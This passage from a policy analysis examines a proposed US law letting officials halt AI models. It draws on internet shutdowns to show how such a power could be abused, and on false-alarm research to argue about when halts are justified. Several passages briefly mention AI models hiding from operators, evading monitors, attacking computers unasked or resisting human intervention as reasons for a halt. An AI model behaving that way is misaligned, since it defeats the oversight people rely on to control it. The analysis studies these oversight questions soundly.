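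Seven days gives companies time to compare records, which Hugging Face and OpenAI did four days after the attack became public. The independent panel's review is modeled on aviation's five-day check, but the panel would review a halt of several companies' models sooner because each extra day of such a halt does more damage. Requiring the Secretary to meet a higher standard after the first week would push officials to run the obvious tests quickly, such as trying the same task on weaker models.

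Paragraph 6 reverses the burden of proof because a week without incident can make a model that is hiding from its operators look safe. It requires proof of resistance first, so that an official can't shift the burden to the developer merely by alleging resistance. The last condition prevents a government from continuing a ruinous halt only because nobody can prove that a weak system is gone.

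## Preventing use of the power for censorship or political control

Governments have long been able to switch off communications in an emergency, so internet shutdowns are the best evidence of how officials might use a power to halt AI systems. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. They wrote for Access Now, a digital rights group that opposes all shutdowns. Their total includes blocks of single platforms such as WhatsApp, and some shutdowns by rebels, hackers or foreign governments.

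| Event at the time | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | The Democratic Republic of the Congo cut off the city of Goma during a rebel offensive |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | Panama cut off a province for nearly two weeks during protests over pensions |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Tanzania cut off the whole country for five days |
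| Exams | 11 | 6 | Iraq cut off the whole country 36 times to prevent cheating |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns, and others had different triggers, such as religious holidays.

Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the shutdowns linked to protests. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety, although most of these protests were against the government. Some reasons were vaguer. The Taliban said its shutdown in Afghanistan was meant to "curb immorality". Papua New Guinea used a law against terrorism and cybercrime to block Facebook for two days over "misinformation and pornography". The block came around the time its prime minister was due in court in a corruption case.

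The timing of a shutdown alone doesn't prove its motive. Access Now's *Breaking records breaking connections* (2026) links internet disruptions in Russia both to alleged drone threats and to major political events. Ukraine does attack Russia with drones, so the official reason may sometimes be true.

The worldwide total is a poor guide to how any one government would behave, because Myanmar (95) and India (65) account for half of it. India is the more useful comparison for the United States, since it is a democracy with written shutdown rules and a Supreme Court that has ruled on them.

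### Egypt in 2011

Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, hours before a march planned to follow Friday prayers, the government ordered internet providers to disconnect. About nine in ten Egyptian networks lost their connection to the global internet within about half an hour. Officials also made mobile operators suspend phone service in some areas. Internet access returned on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

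A 2003 law let the state take over telecoms networks in any case concerning national security, and Vodafone said it had to obey. Officials also used these emergency powers, which let them silence networks, to make operators send their customers text messages supporting the government.

In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two of his former ministers a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds, then about $90 million, for the damage the shutdown did to the economy. It was a rare attempt to make officials pay personally for a shutdown, but a higher court cancelled the fines in 2018.

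### India's rules and what happened to them

In August 2019 the Indian government revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off the region's communications. Newspaper editor Anuradha Bhasin challenged the shutdown, and the Supreme Court ruled on her case in January 2020. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020), the court accepted that the government could impose even a complete shutdown, as long as it was temporary, necessary and proportionate. *Explained* (Singh, 2026) adds that the court forbade indefinite suspensions and required officials to publish their orders.

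The court did not restore Kashmir's internet. When a second case challenged the slow service that officials later allowed, the judges passed the question to a committee of senior civil servants, as Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* describes. Fast mobile internet returned in February 2021, after 550 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*.

Of the 18 states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022, 11 ignored the duty to publish their orders, according to *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024). Even a published order could come too late. In January 2021 officials cut off the internet in parts of Delhi until midnight and posted the order after noon the next day, according to Forbes India's *Were The Republic Day Internet Shutdowns In Delhi, Haryana Necessary?*.

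A case from West Bengal shows the value of publishing shutdown orders. In 2022 the state suspended internet access to prevent cheating in school exams, and released its order only after somebody sued. Once the High Court could read the order, it stayed the shutdown as disproportionate.

The Supreme Court has been inconsistent in enforcing its own ruling. In January 2024 a judge told officials that review committees' orders are "not meant to be put in the cupboard", according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panels orders on JK internet curbs* (2024). But Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns* reports that the court also dismissed an application to enforce its guidelines.

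Several of these safeguards became regulations in November 2024. According to The Indian Express' *Delhi internet shutdown*, officials must now publish each order, with its reasons, area and duration, and must first consider milder measures. An order can last at most 15 days, and a review committee must meet within five days of it.

For telecom shutdowns ordered by India's central government, the committee consists of three senior officials. *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*, an analysis by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, objects that the committee includes no judge and that officials face no penalty for misusing the power. The analysis also found that recent orders in Jammu and Kashmir describe the affected area more precisely than earlier ones but justify the shutdown in the same stock phrases.

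### Delhi in 2026

On 20 July 2026, thousands of supporters of the Cockroach Janta Party marched towards India's Parliament to demand that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign over a leaked exam paper. Mobile internet stopped working in parts of central Delhi, and subscribers received a text message saying that services "have been stopped in your area till further notice". No authority had published an order by that evening, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026), so people could not find out who had cut them off or on what legal grounds.

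Officials issued seven internet suspension orders in five days. Hindustan Times' *12-hour internet shutdown ordered at Jantar Mantar amid protest* reports that the shutdowns ended only after Pradhan resigned and the protesters went home. During the protest, demonstrators had switched to Bitchat Mesh, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. The app's founder, Jack Dorsey, said a government cybercrime office then told the software platform GitHub to remove links to the app.

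In October officials cut mobile internet within four kilometres of a central Delhi junction for 24 hours, before a protest against the head of the Election Commission. The police letter to the phone companies was marked "Top Secret", and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, could not find the shutdown order on government websites.

The series of orders looks more like an attempt to contain the protest than a response to disorder, because it lasted exactly as long as the political dispute. The police did have a public-order problem in July, when some protesters reportedly tried to break through barricades. But the government followed few of its own rules in public, and the five-day review could not have stopped a shutdown that ended after one day.

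### Whether shutdowns achieve their stated aims

Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) compares where people protested in Cairo before and after Egypt's shutdown. On 28 January, protests spread from Tahrir Square to many other parts of the city. Hassanpour argues that people who had lost phone and internet service went outside to find out what was happening and organised with their neighbours. Organisers had already planned a large march for that day, so some of the spread would probably have happened anyway.

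Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) compared daily protests across Indian states in 2016, with and without internet shutdowns. Violence increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Officials may impose shutdowns where they already expect violence, which would produce a similar pattern. Rydzak partly addressed this by tracking how protests developed from day to day.

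Anita Gohdes's *Pulling the Plug* (2015) compares daily records of killings in Syria's civil war with nationwide internet outages. Government forces killed more people around the time of an outage, which suggests that the outages accompanied military offensives and did not serve public safety.

None of the three studies found that a shutdown calmed unrest, and a ban can provoke it. In September 2025, Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the government. Mass protests followed, security forces killed more than 75 people, and the prime minister resigned days after lifting the ban.

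There is less evidence on the other aims. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) questions whether exam shutdowns prevent cheating, because students can use ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces. In 2025, Thailand cut internet, phone and power lines to parts of Myanmar where criminals were running online scams, which was a better reason than most governments have had. But the scam centres switched to satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. Halting a public AI model could fail in the same way, because criminals could move to downloaded models while ordinary users lost the service.

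### How far the comparison holds

AI chatbots carry speech and information. People use them to understand the news, compare political parties and write to officials. Halting one model would be more like blocking one platform than shutting down the internet, because users could still go elsewhere. Access Now counted 94 platform blocks in 40 countries in 2025, the most it has recorded.

Platform blocks also tend to last. The Internet Society found that 70.8% of all shutdowns from 2019 to 2025 ended within a day, but the service blocks still in force had lasted a median of more than 900 days. A government probably feels less pressure to lift a block when most businesses can carry on without the blocked service. A halt of a single AI model could drag on for the same reason, especially if its users had already found a replacement.

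Internet shutdowns are a weaker comparison for an AI halt when the danger is technical. A shutdown stops people from talking to one another, while a halt can switch off one of a model's abilities, such as running code, and leave everyone free to ask it about politics. An independent laboratory can also test whether a model attacks computers when nobody asked it to, but it can't test whether a crowd in Delhi would have rioted if it had been online.

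That advantage disappears if the supposed danger is in the model's answers. Some researchers list manipulation of people as a warning sign, and an official could apply the word to a chatbot that persuades voters to reject the government. Officials could also call the order disabling a capability rather than a halt, and the model would keep working but refuse to discuss certain subjects.

AI evidence is also harder for the public to judge. Anyone in Delhi could see that there was a protest outside Parliament, but few people can tell whether a company's logs show a model evading its monitors. A false technical reason for a halt could therefore go undetected longer than a false claim about public order.

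### Routes to abuse

An official who wanted to punish a company could choose the target first and then look for a trigger. Frontier models handle so many tasks that an investigator would probably find some act of disobedience or concealment by every large developer's models. A narrow trigger therefore limits officials only if the event it describes is rare. Some observers suspected that the June 2026 order against Anthropic was political, and nobody outside the government could settle the question. One test would have been whether officials treated a rival's model with the same fault in the same way.

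A halt could be short and still interfere with an election. Tanzania's five-day internet shutdown covered its general election, and security forces killed protesters during the shutdown. A government could similarly halt a popular chatbot for the last week of a campaign, and a court ruling against it a month later would come too late to restore access before the vote. The government would gain less if voters could easily switch to another model, unless it halted several at once.

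Officials could also cut off particular people. Authorities in Equatorial Guinea have kept the island of Annobón offline since July 2024, after a crackdown on protesters. In Indian-administered Kashmir, police reportedly penalised about 800 people for using VPNs, which can bypass internet restrictions. Suspending AI accounts would attract less attention than either, because a thousand journalists who lost access on the same day might each assume they had broken a company rule.

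The last route is to threaten an order and accept concessions instead. In January 2025 a US law forced TikTok offline for about 14 hours, on national security grounds that the Supreme Court had accepted. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while American firms negotiated to take control of the app's US operations. A sale was the law's declared purpose, so this wasn't a pretext, but the power to shut the company down or spare it gave the president great influence over it.

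Anthropic was in a similar position in June, and it agreed to work with the government on the reported jailbreak and on releases of future models. That agreement may have been a sensible safety measure, but a company whose main product is offline has little chance to refuse unreasonable demands.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But a company has to sue to enforce that rule, and it has no reason to sue if it has just obtained a good settlement.

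### The Kill Switch Act's clauses on users and secrecy

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as a risk. The risk could be of an incident the bill covers, but also of "a violation of law or the terms of service".

This clause requires companies to build the tool. Only the emergency section expressly grants the power to order its use, and that section requires a covered incident and a proportionate response. A court could therefore strike down an order that suspended an opposition party's accounts because another customer's coding agent had misbehaved.

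The U.S. House text does not require a suspended account to be connected to the incident. It also leaves unclear what a company should do if the Secretary identifies an account when there is no emergency. A company that already has the tool, and could be fined up to $2 million a day for other violations of the Act, might find an informal request hard to refuse.

The reference to terms of service is the worst part of the clause, because a company may forbid legal uses of its model, such as writing campaign messages, and the bill would let an official invoke that private rule in an emergency. The term "use pattern" is also so broad that it could describe a thousand copies of a hacking agent or everyone who asks how to organise a strike. Congress could fix both problems by deleting the words about terms of service and limiting suspensions to accounts that took part in the incident or could continue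 it.

Another clause exempts nonpublic information that companies submit under the Act from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Some secrecy is justified because an incident report may contain trade secrets or explain how to repeat an attack, but the report may also be the main evidence for a halt. The exemption doesn't cover the Secretary's own order, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish it. Congress would receive a report on the decision and could keep that report private.

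The company would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. Users get less notice in most internet shutdowns. Subscribers in Delhi did get a message, but it named neither the authority nor the reason. The bill gives only the company, not its users, a right of appeal. After an order, the Secretary must audit whether the company obeyed, but the bill doesn't require anyone to audit the Secretary.

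### What critics and sponsors say

Adam Thierer told Reason that a government kill switch for any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also thinks it raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. According to the magazine, supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

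The constitutional objection to a halt order is strong when the order targets what a model says and much weaker when it stops the model from breaking into computers. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech but let the company argue that its users had a right to receive them. The TikTok ruling suggests that judges may defer to officials who cite national security.

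Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that AI systems can "even resist human intervention" and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, says AI should keep advancing as long as people can control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems.

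Lieu's phrase "clear authority and process" is a good answer to the charge of abuse. According to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), he pointed to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department could restrict only by relying on an export law. Officials have already halted a model without a law designed for the purpose, and they could do so again if the bill were rejected. A law with firm limits could therefore make abuse less likely.

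This bill has few such limits, and it would leave existing export powers in place, so officials could use whichever power suited them better. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, Broadband Breakfast reports, but the first Secretary to hold the new power would work for President Trump. Supporters in both parties should ask whether they would accept the same clauses if their opponents held the power.

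### Testing the safeguards

The delays in this table are rough estimates. They cover only the time before a justified halt could begin.

| Safeguard | What happened with internet shutdowns | Delay to a justified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical trigger | Broad grounds such as "public safety" covered protests and even school exams | About an hour to record the facts, or days if officials must first reproduce the danger |
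| Published reasons | Most Indian states that ordered shutdowns didn't publish, but publication let a court stop one | None, if officials can publish after issuing the order |
| Automatic expiry | The Indian state of Manipur renewed its orders every five days with the same text | None |
| Fast independent review | Indian officials review one another's orders, often after the shutdown is over | None if review follows the order; up to a day if it comes first |
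| Compensation | An Egyptian court cancelled the fines on former leaders | None directly, though officials may hesitate |
| Later audit | India's government kept no official data on shutdowns | None |

Requiring approval before a halt would be the most expensive of these choices. In the running example, waiting another day after two alarms could cost $67 billion on average. At the same rate, spending an hour recording the facts would cost about $2.8 billion, but the record would help to catch forged evidence and give a reviewer something to check. Waiting a day for approval would mostly duplicate a review that could take place while the model is off.

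A five-day review would work better for AI than it has for internet shutdowns in India. Most shutdowns end within a day, before any committee meets, whereas the June order lasted 18 days. But the reviewers have to be independent. Kashmir's experience suggests that even a court may hand a politically sensitive question back to officials.

If halts expire, renewing them should require a demanding test, or officials will copy out the last order as they did in Manipur. A halt can also outlast its original reason. Iran cut off the internet nationwide in January 2026 during protests, later seemed to keep it off because of American and Israeli airstrikes, and had not restored it by August. Officials who want to continue a halt for a new reason should have to issue a new order and prove the new reason. A slow panel could let a halt expire and a dangerous model come back online, so the law could allow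 one extra day for a decision.

Officials can wait a few hours before publishing a halt order, and they should withhold some details for longer. If they had published Amazon's jailbreak in June, attackers could have used it before Anthropic repaired the safeguards. But an attacker learns little from the responsible official's name, the type of danger or the end date, so officials have no good reason to keep those secret.

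Compensation could discourage necessary halts if it were owed whenever an alarm proved false, because even when a single alarm justifies a halt, it would usually prove false. Payment should depend on whether officials had the legally required grounds when they acted. Taxpayers would fund it, so it would help victims more than it would deter officials. Personal fines would deter more, but honest officials would fear them too, so fines should be reserved for people who knowingly falsify evidence.

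An audit a year later can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as halts that always affect the government's critics, though it comes too late to save an election or a bankrupt company. Auditors should also examine warnings that officials ignored, because a government can favour a friendly company by not halting its systems.

Lawmakers could add these paragraphs to the sample trigger clause:

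> 7. The Secretary must publish each order, with its reasons and end date, within 24 hours. The Secretary may withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but must give them to the panel at once and publish them when they are no longer dangerous.
> 8. No order may depend on the opinions that a model expresses or its users hold. An order may suspend an account only if recorded facts connect that account with the danger.
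> 9. Anyone who loses access may ask the panel to review the order. In the 60 days before a national election, the panel must decide within 24 hours.
> 10. Officials must record every request that a developer restrict a model or an account, even if they issue no order, and send the record to the panel within 24 hours.
> 11. If the panel finds that the Secretary lacked the grounds in paragraph 1, the government must compensate the developer and its customers for their direct losses.
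> 12. An auditor independent of the Secretary must publish a yearly review of all orders, all requests, and all serious warnings that led to no action.

Paragraph 8 would cause the hardest disputes. Suppose thousands of AI agents ran fake accounts to spread a false polling date. Officials could act against the fake accounts and the automated deception, as long as they would do the same whichever party benefited. They could not use the clause against a chatbot that gave its users an unflattering opinion of the president.

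Paragraph 10 covers threats made without an order. None of India's rules would catch these, because there is no order to publish or review. Paragraph 10 might make officials and companies more guarded with each other, and a phone call is sometimes the fastest way to stop a dangerous system. But officials could still call immediately, since they would have a day to record the call.

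## Keeping warnings credible after a false alarm

In the running example, a regulator that halted the model after every alarm, as the halt threshold allows, would be wrong about 22 times in 23. Each mistake might weaken the response to later warnings, a problem known as the cry-wolf effect. Engineers might be slower to carry out a halt order, and officials might be less willing to give one.

### Israel in 1973

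In spring 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, began preparing for war under the code name Blue-White. The army formed new units and bought equipment earlier than planned, though accounts differ on how many reservists it called up. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. No attack came, and the alert ended in August.

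Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, claimed in his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978) that he had staged the spring preparations as a deception. He quoted Dayan as saying after the war that Sadat had made him mobilise twice, at a cost of $10 million each time, so Dayan didn't take the third occasion seriously. This account describes a clear cry-wolf effect, but Sadat had an interest in looking cunning, and some historians think he really meant to attack in May and postponed it. Other estimates of the alert's cost are higher.

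Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again in early October. On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that both countries were ready to attack. Five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders saw only an agreed estimate that war was unlikely. That day Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). He did not call up the reserves, on which Israel's defence depended.

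Before dawn on 6 October 1973, a trusted Egyptian source warned that war would begin that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up a few hours before the attack. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Historians have several explanations for the hesitation that don't depend on the false alarm in May. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed intelligence officers' faith in "the concept", a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts much of the blame on Zeira, who let his superiors believe that special listening devices were switched on when they weren't. According to the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute (2020), a later army investigation found that Egypt and Syria knew how heavily Israel relied on the belief that they were deterred, and reinforced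 that belief with false reports of their own fear. Some Israeli leaders also worried that mobilising would provoke a war.

Simple fatigue does not explain well what individuals did. The analysts had presumably seen the false alarm too, yet five of the six expected war. Elazar had prepared for an attack in May and still pressed for full mobilisation on the morning of 6 October. Zeira, who had rightly dismissed the May alarm, remained doubtful until the end. The false alarm may have done most of its damage by improving Zeira's reputation.

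After a needless AI halt, officials could make the same mistake by deferring to whoever opposed it. In the running example, an adviser who dismissed every alarm without looking at the evidence would be right in about 22 of every 23 cases.

### Signals, noise and the alarm threshold

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examines why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American officials had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She distinguishes signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of other information that pointed elsewhere or to nothing. Historians can easily pick out the signals because they know what happened, but officials at the time had to find them among the noise, which included many reports suggesting that Japan would strike the Soviet Union or Southeast Asia. On her account, officials can miss a warning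 without having become complacent.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argues that many causes of intelligence failure are dilemmas that no reorganisation can remove. An agency that has missed an attack can start warning on weaker evidence. It will then miss fewer attacks but give more false alarms, and leaders who have sat through several will respond less to the next warning, even if it is real. Betts also attributes the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology, so a better detector may not help an official who has already decided what to believe.

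American tornado forecasters made the opposite trade-off. Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), examined 31 years of warnings. In 2011, forecasters gave advance warning of 70% of tornadoes. After a deadly tornado season led to calls for fewer false alarms, they apparently began requiring stronger evidence in 2012. The share of false alarms fell, but by 2016 they gave advance warning of only 50% of tornadoes. Most of the additional tornadoes they missed were weak, which limited the harm.

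Forecasters' overall skill at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones had not changed. Brooks and Correia estimate that when about three quarters of warnings are false, cutting that share by one percentage point reduces the share of tornadoes detected by about two percentage points.

Forecasters had earlier partly resolved this dilemma. Between 1986 and the mid-2000s, the share of tornadoes they warned of in advance rose from about a quarter to two thirds, while the share of their warnings that were false alarms fell only slowly. Part of the improvement probably came from new radar, which gave them better evidence. AI regulators should look for better evidence before they argue about how cautious to be.

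### Do false alarms cost lives?

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good case for studying whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other differences. When an area's rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. These differences are large, but the study had no record of whether people had ignored the warnings, and areas with more false alarms might have been more dangerous in some way that the statistics missed.

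Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that reducing false alarms had merit despite the risk of missing storms. But in their paper, he and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse, because the two effects were about equal.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what each household had done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties with higher false alarm rates. A rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

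Oddly, how often people thought false alarms happened made no difference. Almost 65% of them rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, though the actual false-alarm rate was above 50% in most areas. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could have made them complacent. The false-alarm rate also varied only between counties, so the 804 interviews provide far fewer than 804 independent comparisons. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

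A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It matched four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 with official records. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

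The surveys recorded only what people remembered doing or expected to do. Almost everyone surveyed also lived with a very high false-alarm rate (about 87% of warnings in their counties had been false), so the surveys can't show how people would behave if false alarms were rare. According to Trainor and colleagues, most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had also found little or no cry-wolf effect.

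The studies suggest that false alarms probably weaken people's response somewhat, but that many people will keep responding to a warning system that is usually wrong. However, sheltering from a tornado takes only minutes, while an AI halt could stop a company's work for a week. Hurricane evacuations are a closer comparison because they are expensive and disruptive. Even so, the research suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again.

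Failing to warn of a real danger can also reduce trust. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Joseph Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested cause and effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* by having psychology students decide whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended salting at a different probability of frost for each group.

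*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports results for 354 students, including a control group that received no advice. It measures the influence of the advice by comparing how often advised students made the recommended choice with how often the control group did. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Influence of the advice | Expected cost per night |
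|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

Students trusted the advice least and made the most expensive decisions when false alarms were most common. But having the computer warn less often helped only up to a point. At 40%, students said they trusted the forecasts slightly more, yet the advice did not influence them.

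Telling students the probability of frost helped more than changing the threshold. It reduced the average cost from $1,052 to $1,002 a night and raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74. In an earlier version of the experiment, students followed the computer's advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it. Telling them how the computer worked and that following its advice would pay off in the long run made no difference.

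*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports a moderate cry-wolf effect in an experiment where students played a game for small prizes. The highest and lowest false-alarm rates differed by only 15 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms can reduce trust, but a poor guide to how much trust a government would lose after shutting down ChatGPT over a false alarm.

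### The 1976 vaccination campaign and the 2018 missile alert

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and tests showed that the virus had spread around the base. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate everyone in the country, for which Congress provided about $135 million. The pandemic never came, and in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials suspended the campaign over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

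Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not preparing to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared elsewhere. A small chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 was a good reason to order vaccine, but a weaker one to inject millions of healthy people before a second outbreak. Officials overseeing AI can likewise prepare a broad halt without ordering it, and restrict only the model that caused the alarm.

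On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent phones across the islands a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The message told people to seek shelter and said it was not a drill. Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones because it had no such message ready.

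Before ordering an AI halt, a regulator should write the notice that will end it and test that this notice can reach everyone who receives the halt order. A hospital that hears about the shutdown but not the restoration could go on working without the model for days.

### When a successful halt looks like a mistake

A successful halt can look like a false alarm, because no disaster follows in both cases. Israel's alert in May 1973, for example, was a success if Sadat had planned to attack and postponed because Israel was ready, but Israelis would still have seen an expensive alert followed by no war.

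The year 2000 computer bug caused a similar argument. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new date, and very little failed. Critics pointed out that countries that spent much less also had few problems. This is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries also used software that others had already repaired.

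A quiet week during an AI halt does very little to show whether the halt was necessary, because the model is off. Investigators need evidence that would differ depending on whether the danger was real. They can run an isolated copy under the original conditions and see whether it repeats the behaviour. They can also search for stolen passwords, hidden copies and unfinished attacks, or check whether a similar model that stayed in service did any harm.

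Suppose such a search finds traces in 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones. After the single alarm in the running example, finding traces would raise the chance that the danger was real from 4.3% to about 42%. Finding none would lower it to about 0.9%. Investigators should write down what they expect to find before they look. Otherwise, both the officials who ordered the halt and their critics can claim that any result supports them.

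In some cases, it will remain unclear whether the danger was real. Officials should then publish their estimate of the probability that it was, and not claim to have averted a disaster, because exaggerated claims of success also damage trust when people learn how weak the evidence was.

### How lost trust raises the halt threshold

The threshold formula counted only the immediate harm from a halt. If a false alarm also makes later halts less effective, that future harm belongs in the calculation. Call it T. Officials incur it only when the danger wasn't real, which has a probability of 1 − p, so a halt is worthwhile when

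p × s × L > C + (1 − p) × T

The threshold becomes (C + T) / (s × L + T).

We can estimate T in the running example over the next ten years. The regulator can expect about 0.47 real alarms in that time, and a fully effective halt would prevent a $500 billion loss in each case. Future halts are therefore worth about $234 billion before subtracting their costs. If one false alarm made them 2% less effective, perhaps because companies obeyed more slowly or hid evidence, T would be about $4.7 billion.

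| How much less effective one false alarm makes later halts | Harm from lost trust | Threshold for halting one model for a week | Threshold for halting all frontier models for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | None | 0.24% | 4% |
| 2% | $4.7 billion | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | $11.7 billion | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 10% | $23.4 billion | 4.7% | 8.3% |

A single alarm means a 4.3% chance of danger, which barely justifies halting every frontier model with no loss of effectiveness. Even a 2% loss makes that halt unjustified. Halting one model is still justified unless the loss approaches 10%, and the loss would probably be smaller because that halt would affect fewer people.

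Lost trust is also a reason to wait for a second alarm when a day's delay is tolerable. If each false alarm does $4.7 billion of harm to trust, halting all frontier models immediately loses about $2.9 billion on average, while waiting is still worth about $14.3 billion because nearly all false alarms would end without a halt.

The percentages are guesses, and none of the tornado studies measured anything that could replace them. But the table does show that the argument for protecting credibility has limits. After two independent alarms, the chance of danger in the table is 67%, far above every threshold. An official who ignores evidence that strong to protect the government's credibility is making a mistake, and would probably lose more credibility if the danger proved real.

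### Earning belief for the next warning

Officials should state a probability when they announce a halt. If a regulator says a model is dangerous and it turns out to be safe, the regulator looks wrong. If the regulator instead says there is about a 4% chance of a catastrophe and explains why that justifies a short halt, people can understand that the alarm will usually be false. The icy-roads experiment supports giving the probability as well as the advice.

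One halt can't show whether a 4% estimate was right, though. The regulator in the running example gets about one alarm a year and a real one about every 21 years, so checking its estimates against events could take generations. It could build a record sooner by publishing forecasts about smaller matters, such as whether a laboratory will reproduce a reported fault, and reporting how often they come true.

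After a halt, officials should publish what investigators found, including any mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, but 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few thought they had been lied to. Without the evidence, the public can't tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one. This is partly why the dispute over whether the June 2026 order was a false alarm has lasted.

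People harmed by a mistaken precaution are more likely to accept the next one if somebody compensates them. Congress made the federal government responsible for injury claims before the 1976 swine flu vaccinations began, and the government later paid many of them. The sample clause in the section on preventing political misuse provides compensation only when officials lacked legal grounds for a halt, so a patient injured by a lawful but needless halt would get nothing. A fund outside the regulator's budget could cover serious physical injuries regardless of fault.

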